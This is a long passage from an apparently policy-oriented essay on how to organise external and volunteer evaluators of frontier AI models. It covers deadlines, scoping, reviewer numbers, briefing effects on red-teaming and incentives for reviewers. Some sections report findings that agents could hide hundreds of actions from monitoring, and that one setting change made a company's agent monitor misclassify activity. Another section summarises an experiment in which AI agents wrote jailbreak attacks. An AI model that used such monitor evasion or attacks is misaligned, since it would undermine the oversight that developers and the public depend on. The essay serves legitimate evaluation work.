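Other evaluators have had similar deadlines. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders had about a week with each of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio agreed to assess GPT-6 Astra's biology capabilities in five business days before OpenAI released the model in September 2026. SecureBio reduced the scope of the assessment and then got only four days. Dave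 Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. He expects the problem to get worse.

These periods are much shorter than those in published standards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

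Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious flaws, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A clean result after four days is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. But longer evaluations take up company staff time and may delay a release, and the company may change the model so much in four weeks that evaluators test something different from what it releases.

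Short deadlines are even harder to meet with volunteers, because the programme needs more of them. Suppose a task needs 60 hours of testing, and each volunteer can give three hours a week but spends the first hour being briefed. With a one-week deadline, each person contributes two hours of testing, so the programme needs 30 people. With a four-week deadline, each contributes 11 hours, so it needs only six.

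Briefing volunteers beforehand, perhaps on an older model, would reduce the 30 to 20. But volunteers are generally better suited to work that isn't tied to a launch date, such as reviewing published risk reports or testing public models. If a company offers four days with an unreleased model, a programme should probably send paid staff or decline.

### Can six people cover a frontier company?

When Anthropic let six METR employees into its offices in October 2026, some security professionals doubted that six was enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access would give them.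 In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

Very small teams have found serious flaws. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that anyone was much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. At OpenAI that summer, two researchers from METR and Redwood found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

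These results fit Krell's experience that two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they have time to reach. He objects when people then draw conclusions about the areas nobody reached, and he seems right to, because finding no flaws in one monitoring system is weak evidence that the others have none.

A small team can sometimes draw conclusions about a whole company from a random sample of its records. If evaluators check 300 records drawn at random from a year of agent activity and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than about 1% of that year's records, however many there are. The company has to let them draw the sample themselves, and they have to be able to recognise a violation. Even then, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 violations in a million records, which isn't very reassuring if a single one could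 be catastrophic.

A team that is too small to cover everything can more realistically narrow the audit's claim to what the available people can check properly, and list what they didn't examine. Adding volunteers won't make up for the shortage, partly because volunteers usually can't see confidential material.

### Dividing an audit into pieces

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is a good example of turning a vague question into claims that people can check. As Mowshowitz sets out, Apollo will assess four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers:

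- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Each claim needs different evidence. For example, training data is relevant to the claim about rewards, while checking the claim about internal use depends on activity records. A team could report on one claim even if it ran out of time for another.

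A volunteer programme can divide the work further. Suppose a company's published risk report claims that novices who used its chatbot got no further in planning a chemical synthesis than novices who used a search engine, in English or Swahili. The table shows how an organiser might split up the job of checking this claim. The hours are guesses that a programme should replace after its first round.

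| Piece | Reviewer | Hours | What to hand in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the study large enough to detect a difference that matters? | Statistician | 3 | The smallest difference it could have detected |
| Did the scoring separate working procedures from useless ones? | Chemist | 3 | Any scoring rule that would mislead, with a reason |
| Did the novices get a realistic chance to bypass the safeguards? | Red teamer | 3 | Methods that the study left out |
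| Were the Swahili questions as clear as the English ones? | Fluent Swahili speaker | 2 | Mistranslations, and whether each made the task harder |
| Does the summary match the detailed results? | Careful generalist | 2 | Each mismatch, with page numbers |

Each of these pieces takes an evening or less and needs no confidential access. Each is also specific enough that a volunteer can tell when she has finished. An instruction to "review chapter 4" has no clear stopping point, so a conscientious person might spend 12 hours on it.

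The organiser should write down the scope before anyone starts. Kalkar and colleagues say this record should include the version of the system, its permitted and excluded uses, the people who use it or may be affected by it, and anything the evaluators didn't review. They would also require a fresh review when the company deploys an updated model. A cut-off date also helps. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July 2026, because the company was expanding the system while they worked. Without a cut-off date, volunteers could spend their few hours on different versions of the same system.

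Organisers should give each volunteer only the access their task requires. The Swahili speaker needs the questions and their translations but not the model's source code, and limiting the confidential material she sees means fewer restrictions on what she can say later. If a task does need a private model, the organiser should set up and test the accounts before the volunteer's first evening.

The report form can be short. SecureBio says publicly that its own reports disclose which versions of a model it could use, for how long, who funded the work, which tests it ran, and whether any redactions affect the conclusions. The organiser can fill in most of this once for everyone. That leaves the volunteer to record:

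- what she checked, and what she didn't get to
- what she found, with enough detail for someone else to repeat it
- how serious she thinks it is, and why
- how confident she is
- how many hours she spent

The hours spent on each task show the organiser which tasks were too big, though they are easy to leave out. The list of unfinished work matters even more, because without it a reader can't tell whether a part of the system passed or was never tested.

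### Who stays responsible

A paid lead should run the audit. The lead divides the work, answers questions, follows up on late reports, repeats the test behind any serious finding, and signs the final report. If a volunteer drops out, the lead does the missing work or tells readers about the gap. It would be unfair to hold a volunteer responsible for a deadline she can't control, and unwise to rely on her in a week when her own job gets busy.

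The lead also needs a contact at the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a liaison to coordinate an assessment, make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to it, and publish which recommendations they intend to adopt. Someone then has to check that the companies have adopted them. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they hadn't verified the fixes. A volunteer programme should set aside paid hours for retesting, because the volunteers may have left by then.

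Supervision is the main demand on staff time that programmes overlook when they use volunteers. Suppose the lead spends three hours on each volunteer, including the briefing and checking the report. The 30 people in the one-week example would take 90 hours of her time and produce only 60 hours of testing, which she could have done herself in a third less time. The six people in the four-week example would take 18 hours. A programme that splits its work too finely may therefore get less from its volunteers than it puts into supervising them, unless they know something that the lead doesn't.

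### What happens when reviewers have too much to do

Some evidence about heavy workloads comes from financial auditing, where many companies end their financial year in December and their auditors get busy at once. In *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, Dennis López and Gary Peters (2012) found that audits done under more of this pressure were associated with larger abnormal accruals. These are parts of a company's reported profit that its cash receipts and normal business don't explain, and researchers treat them as a sign that managers adjusted the figures and the auditor allowed it. The measure is indirect, since nobody observed the auditors missing anything.

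In *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction* (2019), Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues surveyed auditors, many of whom said they worked past the point at which they thought quality began to suffer. Volunteers work far fewer hours on an audit, but on top of a full-time job. Many AI researchers also have busy seasons around conference deadlines and exams, which a programme could easily avoid.

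Machine-learning conferences have responded to large numbers of submissions by requiring authors to review. In 2025 CVPR, the largest computer vision conference, did this and said that it might reject the papers of anyone who reviewed irresponsibly. It later did reject some papers that it would otherwise have accepted. NeurIPS made a similar threat that year. These rules show how hard it has become to find willing reviewers, but the conferences introduced them without a control group, so it is difficult to tell whether they improved reviews. The rules wouldn't transfer well to AI safety audits anyway, because a volunteer evaluator usually has no paper under consideration and can leave.

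In *Peer review analysis in the field of radiation oncology*, Käsmann, Schröder and colleagues (2020) analysed survey answers from 154 radiation oncology researchers in German-speaking countries. About half had reviewed four or fewer manuscripts in 2018, while 19 had reviewed at least 13. One assignment every three months is therefore a sensible starting point for an AI programme, with an upper limit for the keenest volunteers, who might otherwise end up with most of the work.

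### Matching by expertise

The respondents in Käsmann and colleagues' survey turned down an average of 11 invitations each in 2018. Their most common reasons were the manuscript's subject (60%) and the effort involved (55%). These reasons are self-reported, and the survey didn't measure whether well-matched reviewers wrote better reviews. Still, an invitation that names the exact question and the expected hours addresses both reasons. "Could you spend three hours checking the scoring rules for a synthesis task?" will probably be accepted more often than "Would you like to help with our chemistry audit?"

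To match people this way, a programme needs fairly detailed records of each volunteer's expertise, because "chemist" covers both people who design drugs and people who test paint. It helps to ask volunteers for two or three questions on which they would trust their own judgement, and one that colleagues often wrongly assume they can help with.

The reviewer whose expertise best fits a task may also be the wrong choice. Someone who helped develop a test knows it better than anybody but is unlikely to notice if it measures the wrong thing. This is another reason to include someone from outside the field.

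### How many reviewers a task needs

Suppose each reviewer finds any given flaw with probability 0.3, and that reviewers succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of three finds it is one minus the chance that all of them miss it:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

Shared blind spots lower this figure too. If half the flaws are invisible to all three reviewers and each finds the other half with probability 0.6, each still finds 30% of all flaws, but the group finds only:

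0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 0.47

The table extends this to larger groups.

| Reviewers | Share of flaws found if independent | Share found if half are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

When reviewers share a blind spot, adding a fourth similar reviewer raises the share of flaws the group finds by only about two percentage points. Suppose the programme instead recruits an outsider who finds none of the flaws the others can see but 30% of those they can't. She catches only 15% of all flaws, half as many as each of her colleagues, and would probably do badly on an entrance test they wrote. Yet she raises the group's share from 47% to 62%, nearly eight times the gain from another similar reviewer. She would be the better choice even if she found only 5% of the flaws the others can't see.

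Reviewers who share a blind spot can't easily detect it by comparing notes. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same method works for flaws. If two reviewers find 30 flaws each and 18 are the same, the estimated total is:

30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50

The method estimates only the number of flaws that the reviewers are able to see. The two have found 42 different flaws between them, which suggests that eight remain. But we would expect the same results if the system had 100 flaws and the reviewers were unable to see 50 of them, as in the example with the blind spot.

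Overlap between reviewers' findings is still a useful guide to staffing. If two similar reviewers find mostly different flaws, many flaws of the kind they can spot remain, and a third similar reviewer is worth adding. If they find mostly the same flaws, the programme should look for a different kind of reviewer or move on. For small tasks with little at stake, such as checking page numbers, one reviewer and a quick look from the lead are enough. Two independent reviewers seem a reasonable minimum for any claim that could change whether a company releases a model.

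### Writing the briefing

The wording of a briefing affects what testers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions just asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others ran to more than 500 words. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

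They then ran an experiment with AI agents as the testers. They took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic and Meta had written for people, and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm: physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy. They wrote each of these at three levels of precision, which produced 45 versions. For physical harm, for example, the broadest version mentioned only physical harm, the next mentioned loss of life, and the narrowest named a particular poison. An AI model wrote and refined 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five models, one of them a copy of itself. Another AI model judged whether the attacks had worked. The table shows the success rates across 20,812 usable results.

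| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named more narrowly | 16.1% |
| One specific harm named | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Attacks involving physical harm or harm to autonomy succeeded less often as the instructions became more precise, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions worked best. Against one well-guarded model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded under the broad instruction about physical harm and about 5% under the narrower ones, apparently because naming a severe danger caused the model to refuse.

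The figures for examples and definitions are less certain because Feffer and colleagues didn't vary these features themselves. Each set of instructions either had them or lacked them throughout, and with only five sets, some other difference between them could explain part of the gap. A high success rate also doesn't guarantee a good audit, since a tester who copies one example 50 times may succeed often but find only one flaw.

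People may also react differently from AI agents. A definition of harm that makes a model more cautious might help a volunteer understand the job. The finding that carries over most safely to volunteers is that, in the experiment, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success almost as much as changing the model under attack. So if a briefing never mentions psychological harm and nobody reports any, the lack of reports is very weak evidence about the model.

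A programme could brief half its testers narrowly and half broadly, then compare what they find. Each briefing could include two or three very different examples, so that testers don't all copy the same approach, and leave the last half hour for testers to pursue whatever they find suspicious. The final report should include the instructions, or describe them if the exact wording would help someone misuse the model.

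### Calibration and disagreement

Even experienced reviewers may use a scale differently. Feffer and colleagues scored each answer out of 10 and counted 6 or more as a successful attack. If people did the scoring, two reviewers with almost the same opinion could give a 5 and a 6, and so disagree about whether the attack succeeded.

Scoring a few shared cases before the real work starts can expose such differences. The lead might choose five answers, two obvious and three borderline, and have everyone score them alone. The group then discusses only the cases they disagreed on. The cause is often a gap in the rules, such as whether a dangerous answer with one wrong step still counts. The lead should add the decision to the rules and give the same five cases to anyone who joins later. This takes about one hour out of six, so it makes sense only for tasks that several people will score.

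Simple agreement is a poor measure of whether calibration has worked. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10% of answers as dangerous, completely at random. They will agree 82% of the time, because both call most answers safe:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A more informative measure is how often both of them marked an answer as dangerous when at least one did.

Reviewers should hand in their findings before they see anyone else's. Otherwise a confident professor may settle the matter before the student who noticed the problem has spoken. When two reports conflict, the lead should find out whether the reviewers disagree about what the model did or only about how serious it was. If they disagree about what the model did, somebody can rerun the test. If they disagree only about seriousness, a third person with relevant experience can give an opinion, and the final report can include both views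 if they still differ. Averaging severity scores of 2 and 9 into a 5.5 would hide from readers that one expert was alarmed.

### Letting AI tools sort reports

A programme that receives hundreds of reports may not have enough people to read them all promptly. AI tools can group duplicates, point out missing fields and suggest which expert should read each report. They can also warn a reader that a report contains graphic material. A person can correct mistakes in any of these jobs fairly easily.

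Using a tool to decide which reports matter is riskier. When METR and Redwood spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe as often unreliable. A tool may be especially likely to misjudge unusual findings, which are a large part of why a programme recruits outsiders.

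A tool should therefore decide the order in which people read reports, and shouldn't discard any without a check. If it marks 800 of 1,000 reports as unimportant, the lead could read a random 100 of those 800. If two of them matter, the 800 probably include about 16 that do, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from 2 to about 56. That may be acceptable if the two reports were about misspelt warnings, which can wait, but not if either described a way round a safeguard against weapons.

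A model shouldn't sort complaints about itself, and confidential findings shouldn't go to a service run by a competitor of the company under audit. If a dozen volunteers submit one report each, the lead can read them all without a sorting tool.

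## Awards, named credit and public records: do they bring more and better work?

A programme that can't pay its evaluators can still credit them. Credit might attract more people, get more work out of them, keep them longer, or make their work better, and it could easily do one of these without the others. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on credit for AI evaluators, so the evidence comes from academic refereeing, Wikipedia, and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

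### What an evaluator can receive besides money

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (2023), which set out the model's risks, thanked the outside testers by name and stated that taking part was not an endorsement of the company's plans. The disclaimer was sensible, because readers may assume that the professors listed approved of the release. Such a list shows that an evaluator was trusted with an unreleased model, but it doesn't distinguish testers whose warnings the company ignored from those who had no complaints.

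Co-authorship is worth more to academics. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions for AI models, offered it to people whose questions the organisers accepted. Security researchers have long had halls of fame, which are public lists of people who reported valid flaws. In *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, Ruohonen and Allodi (2018) call a place on one a good "abstract business card" for someone who wants a job in security. They note that Nokia kept a hall of fame although it ran no bounty. Many bounty platforms also give rankings and badges to the most productive hunters.

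| Form of credit | What the evaluator gains | What a secrecy agreement can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Name in a system card | Proof that a company gave her early access | Any account of what she tested or found |
| Co-authorship | A publication that universities count | The paper, or her say over its contents |
| Certificate | A document to show an employer | The name of the company or model, which leaves the certificate vague |
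| Hall of fame | Lasting public thanks for a valid flaw | Details of the flaw, and so any sign of how hard it was to find |
| Ranking | A comparison with other testers, and perhaps invitations to private tests | Results from anything confidential |
| Published report under her name | Evidence of how she thinks | Part of the evidence, the timing, or the whole report |

A volunteer should know before she starts what she will be able to say about the work afterwards. The programme could agree a sentence with the company, such as "I tested the chemistry safeguards of an unreleased model in spring 2026." Without one, her agreement may prevent her from even confirming that she took part.

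Referees have a similar problem, since most journals keep their names secret. Publons, now called Web of Science Reviewer Recognition, lets them build a record of their reviews, which they can add to their profile on ORCID, a register of researchers. In 2016 it could already credit people for reviews they published anonymously, according to *A Practical Guide for Improving Transparency and Reproducibility in Neuroimaging Research*. But Felisi and colleagues point out that universities and funders seldom consider such records when they hire or promote people. A new register of AI evaluators would probably have the same weakness until employers started using it.

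### Offering credit in advance

A Romanian business and economics journal emailed 1,865 academics to ask them to join its pool of reviewers. Zaharie and Seeber (2018), in *Are non-monetary rewards effective in attracting peer reviewers?*, used the campaign as an experiment. They divided the academics into four groups with similar mixes of faculty, university type, rank and gender. One group received a plain invitation. The other three were offered publication of their names and a certificate on request, each group on a different condition: joining the pool, completing at least one review, or the quality and quantity of their reviews.

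The results cover only people who opened the email and accepted on the day it arrived, so that colleagues had little time to compare invitations. That day, 735 people opened it and 306 of them accepted.

| Condition for the credit | Accepted, of those who opened the email | Women | Men | Manuscripts they offered to review each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit offered | 41.8% | 40% | 43% | 5.1 |
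| Joining the pool | 44.5% | 47% | 41% | 5.3 |
| Completing a review | 47.0% | 50% | 43% | 5.0 |
| Quality and quantity | 32.8% | 40% | 23% | 4.6 |

Offering credit for joining or for completing a review may have helped a little, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. Tying credit to performance seems to have discouraged people, although even this result is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

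The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a 60% fall in the number of people willing to review. That number comes from a statistical model of the odds of accepting, and in the model it applies to men at public universities. The raw figures for all men give the same answer:

(23 ÷ 77) ÷ (43 ÷ 57) ≈ 0.40

The odds that a man would accept fell by 60%, but the share of men who accepted fell by a little under half, and the share of all academics who accepted fell by about a fifth. Women accepted just as often under the performance condition as with no credit.

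Academics at private universities accepted less often with any of the three offers of credit (25% to 39%) than with no credit (59%). Zaharie and Seeber suggest that publishing a name lets a private employer see that its staff are spending time on something else. This result is uncertain because fewer than 100 of the people who opened the email worked at private universities. But the explanation is plausible, and it would also apply to an engineer at a software company who reviews AI models at weekends. A programme should ask people before publishing their names, even to thank them.

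Zaharie and Seeber think the performance condition felt controlling to people who review out of enjoyment or duty. They also worry that it discourages the most capable referees, but the evidence for that is weaker, because the link with research output was only marginal and the academics who accepted were no more or less productive than those who refused. The experiment recorded how many manuscripts people offered to review, which hardly differed between the groups, but not how many they actually reviewed or how well.

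### Awards that nobody expected

Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, and most use pseudonyms, so an award there has almost no career value. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested whether an award would still keep newcomers editing the German-language site. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, she screened out new editors who were vandals, advertisers or had barely contributed. She then picked 150 at random from the 370 or so who remained that month. Those 150 received the "Edelweiss with Star", a small picture with a message on their personal discussion page, and their pseudonyms went on an official list. The others received nothing and probably didn't know the award existed.

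In the following month, 42% of the award winners were active on Wikipedia, compared with 35% of the others. For edits to articles alone, the figures were 36% and 32%. The gap in activity lasted a year. It was five percentage points in the first three months and three points in each of the next three quarters, though some winners had received further awards by then. Winners were also more likely to join discussions about articles (19% against 13%), which is fairly dull but necessary work in a volunteer project.

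With 4,007 editors, this is the strongest experiment on symbolic awards described here, but Gallus herself is careful about it. She calculates how likely such a result is to be true, given how plausible the idea was beforehand. If only 5% of ideas like this one are right, a study with 99% power (the chance of detecting a real effect) and a 5% false-positive rate gives:

(0.99 × 0.05) ÷ (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

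If 20% of such ideas are right, the answer rises to 83%. It seems quite plausible that newcomers like being thanked, so the higher figure is probably more accurate, but repeating the experiment would help a lot.

Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, studied 200 editors from the most productive 1% on English Wikipedia. None had ever received a "barnstar", an award that editors give each other. The researchers gave one to a randomly chosen half and followed all 200 editors for 90 days. Five of the award recipients stopped editing altogether, compared with 14 of the others.

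The headline result is that barnstars raised median productivity by 60%. By the end, the median winner's running total of edits was 2.94 times what she had done in the month before the award, compared with 2.21 times in the other group. These figures give 60% only if both totals include that earlier month:

(2.94 − 1) ÷ (2.21 − 1) ≈ 1.60

If they don't, the increase is 33%, which is still a lot for an award that costs nothing.

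More worryingly, they also found that twelve of the 100 winners later received more barnstars from other editors, compared with two of the 100 in the other group. These twelve had been no more productive than the other winners, so an award apparently makes people look more deserving of the next one. If a well-known AI programme names an evaluator of the year, other organisers may invite her because of the title and overlook an equally good colleague.

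Awards helped on Wikipedia, but the Romanian journal gained little from offering credit. The two settings differ in many ways, but timing probably explains part of the gap. The journal promised a conditional reward, whereas the Wikipedia awards came as a surprise after people had done the work, so recipients could not feel that the awards were being used to control them. The outcomes also differ, because the Wikipedia editors had already shown that they liked editing, while the Romanian academics were deciding whether to start.

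Surprise is hard to maintain, however. If a programme thanks its three best reviewers after every audit, people will soon expect it, and in a team of 12, everyone can see who wasn't thanked. Gallus didn't randomise her higher awards because people who had won the first might have worked for the second and felt let down if they didn't get it. There is also some dispute about how rewards affect newcomers. She quotes a 2014 paper in which Restivo and van de Rijt warned that rewards may be counterproductive for editors who aren't yet part of the core community.

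### Badges with a visible target

Stack Overflow gives badges for reaching targets that everyone can see. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013) used the site's records from July 2008 to December 2010 to study two badges for voting on other people's posts. One required 300 votes, and the other required 600 votes on questions.

People voted more often as they approached a target, then almost immediately returned to roughly their usual rate. They mostly kept up their other activities on the site, so they spent extra time voting, except that before the 600-vote badge they voted less on answers, which didn't count towards it.

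Anderson and colleagues explain this with a model in which each person has a preferred way to divide her actions. Moving away from it carries a penalty equal to the sum of the squared changes. If she would naturally spend 10% of her actions on voting and 90% on everything else, raising voting to 20% carries a penalty of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, while raising it to 30% carries a penalty of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, four times as much. She also values a distant badge less, because she may leave the site before she earns it. So she changes her habits only slightly at first, and more as the badge gets close.

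In the model, badges work best when they are surprisingly hard to earn. In one simulation, a user who would otherwise have taken about five rewarded actions in her whole time on the site contributed most to it when the badge required 75. Two badges with well-separated thresholds also worked better than one big badge. This advice depends on people valuing the badge highly, and it suits tasks that take seconds, since a volunteer who reviews three risk reports a year would need 25 years to reach 75.

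Later studies cast doubt on how much badges do. Anderson and colleagues had no control group and looked only at people who earned the badge. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, found that only about 20% of Stack Overflow users respond to badges and that part of the apparent effect is a statistical artefact. For example, someone who votes 30 times on one day in ten and never on the other nine can reach 300 votes only on a voting day. A graph centred on the day people earned the badge will therefore show a peak there even if nobody wanted the badge. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) also reports that the effect depends on the type of user.

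The table shows which outcomes these four studies measured.

| Study | Joining | Amount of work | Staying | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaharie and Seeber | No clear gain; a probable fall when credit depended on performance | Promises only, with no clear difference | Not measured | Not measured |
| Gallus | Not measured | More editors at every level of activity | 42% against 35% after a month | Not measured |
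| Restivo and van de Rijt | Not measured | 60% more edits, or 33% | 5 of 100 stopped, against 14 | Not measured |
| Anderson and colleagues | Not measured | More votes before the badge, then a return to normal | Not measured | Not measured |

The last column matters most for an audit. An evaluator who submits 60% more reports is no help if the extra ones are trivial, and some people will learn to produce whatever a programme counts with little effort. Ruohonen and Allodi found a hint of this on Open Bug Bounty, a platform that doesn't pay for the flaws people report. It handled nearly 160,000 website flaws between 2015 and late 2017, most of them reported by a small number of people. Ruohonen and Allodi conclude that a bounty can gather plenty of reports without money, but that the lack of pay tends to increase the focus on quantity over quality.

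### Naming reviewers and publishing their reviews

Experiments on public records of reviews do measure the quality of the reviews. A journal can tell authors who reviewed their paper, publish the review, or do both, and Aczel and colleagues recommend treating these as separate decisions.

In a trial at the British medical journal *BMJ*, reported in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (1999), Susan van Rooyen and colleagues sent 125 papers to two reviewers each. They randomly chose one reviewer from each pair to be named to the paper's authors. The signed and anonymous reviews were equally good, and the reviewers took about the same time and made similar recommendations. The main drawback was in recruitment, as 35% of the reviewers who would have to sign declined, compared with 23% of the others. At those rates, an editor who needed 16 reviewers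 would have to send about 25 invitations instead of 21, a manageable increase.

The *BMJ* then made signing its normal practice. In a second trial, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web* (2010), van Rooyen and colleagues told half the reviewers that their reviews might appear online if the journal accepted the paper. Review quality again did not clearly differ between the two groups, but the reviewers who were told this spent about 25 minutes longer on each review.

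In the trial, 55% of the people approached refused to take part, but by Publons' figures about half of all journal review invitations fail anyway. Everyone approached knew that the journal might post their review, so the trial had no comparison group for refusals.

These quality scores depend on editors' and authors' opinions of a review. A 1998 trial by Fiona Godlee and colleagues instead measured how many weaknesses reviewers found in a paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* describes how the researchers asked some reviewers to sign their reviews and others to stay anonymous, and hid the authors' names from some reviewers in each group. All of them reviewed the same paper, in which the researchers had planted eight weaknesses. On average they noticed about two, and signing made no clear difference. This is perhaps the most useful result for AI audits, since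 an audit exists to find what is wrong, but the low detection rate is discouraging.

Publishing reviews seems to deter few reviewers if they can stay anonymous. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) examined 18,525 reviews from five journals before and during a pilot by the publisher Elsevier. Publication didn't significantly reduce referees' willingness to review. But only about 8% agreed to publish their names with their reports, so we can't infer much about how referees would have reacted to compulsory signing.

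A public record can also be limited to one fact about a review, such as how long it took. When the *Journal of Public Economics* told some referees that it would publish their turnaround times, they became somewhat faster, and the quality of their reports barely changed. The effect was smaller than that of cash, and it was strongest among tenured professors, who responded less to money and deadlines. An AI programme that often receives reports late could try this, though publishing the times might embarrass slow volunteers into leaving.

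### Criticising a possible employer

The *BMJ* reviewers were mostly established doctors and researchers who assessed papers by people who couldn't hire or fire them. An early-career AI evaluator may be reviewing the company she most wants to work for. Suppose that she has a 10% chance of a job there, that the job would be worth $200,000 more to her than her next best option, and that a harsh signed review would reduce her chance to 8%. The review then costs her:

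0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000

The numbers are invented, but they show why a small risk can matter. The risk could affect what she writes even if nobody threatens her and she is wrong about how the company would react. If she is unpaid, $4,000 is a high price for one blunt paragraph. It would be easier to write "could be clearer" when she means "doesn't support the conclusion".

Aczel and colleagues make a similar argument about journals. They expect fear of retaliation to most affect early-career reviewers, minorities and people at less prestigious institutions, and note that reviewers may also sign favourable reviews to please powerful authors. Signing audits publicly could therefore benefit evaluators who flatter the company.

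The evidence is mixed on whether named reviewers are softer. In a trial by Elizabeth Walsh and colleagues, 76% of reviewers agreed to sign. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* reports that the signed reviews were better and more courteous, but took longer and were more favourable to the authors. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of the research, covers several other studies. One used software to measure the tone of reviews and found that people who chose to sign were more positive. In another, most of the 12 software engineering reviewers thought they wrote more "bland and cautious" reviews when they weren't anonymous. A third found that journals' signing policies made no appreciable difference to how much reviewers hedged.

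Some of this could be selection, because people are more willing to sign a favorable review. A kinder tone also isn't necessarily a problem. The audit loses nothing if a reviewer writes "this section has three errors" instead of "this section is incompetent". But the reviewer might mention only two of the errors, and researchers can't detect that omission by studying tone.

### Named, delayed and pseudonymous records

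A programme can credit a junior evaluator in several ways without exposing her, but first it has to decide whom it is hiding her name from. Leaving her name out of the published report protects her from readers, but a company that gave her access to an unreleased model already knows it. Her name can be kept from the company only if she works solely with public models and published documents, and someone outside the company holds the list of names.

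A **named record**, published with the report, gives the evaluator the most immediate credit and lets readers check her conflicts of interest. It suits senior people and anyone whose findings are unlikely to offend. It also gives an evaluator who cares what others think of her a strong motive to work hard, as Bénabou and Tirole's model would predict.

A **delayed record** adds the evaluator's name later, perhaps a year after publication. This can help with secrecy, since the model will be public by then. It protects the evaluator less than it seems to, because she knows while writing that the company will eventually see her name. A 12-month delay gives almost no protection to a student who expects to look for a job in 18 months. It would be better to let the evaluator decide at the end of the delay whether to be named.

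A **pseudonymous record** lets a reviewer build a reputation under an invented name. Gallus's results suggest that credit can motivate people even when only they know who earned it. But a pseudonym is no use on a CV unless someone trustworthy can confirm that it belongs to her. The programme could do this privately, at her request, for an employer she chooses. Readers also can't check a pseudonymous reviewer for conflicts of interest, so the programme has to do that and publish a short statement of each reviewer's ties. Some specialists will want a pseudonym because their work is sensitive. For example, a virologist may not want strangers to know that she has tested whether a model helps people make pathogens.

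The programme could also record service separately from findings by publishing a yearly list of everyone who took part and how many reviews each completed, while the team signed each report jointly. Publons offers something similar to referees whose reviews stay anonymous. The list should cover several audits, because if it covered only one, by a team of three with a single chemist, everybody would know who wrote the criticism of the chemistry tests.

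For most volunteer programmes, the yearly list seems the best default, with the choice to sign individual findings once the report is final. An evaluator can no longer soften the text at that point, although she may have softened it earlier if she always meant to sign. The invitation should state which record the programme uses, because people who discover halfway through that their names will be public have good reason to feel cheated.

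### What to offer AI evaluators

The Wikipedia experiments support sending each newcomer an unexpected thank-you note after their first finished assignment, saying specifically what was useful. Writing it takes the lead a few minutes. If it worked as well as Gallus's award did, a programme with 40 newcomers would keep about three more of them active in the following month. The Romanian results are evidence against advertising credit for the best reviewers as a way to recruit, and they give little reason to expect that a certificate will attract anyone who wasn't already interested. A certificate may still be worth giving, since a student may need one for a job application.

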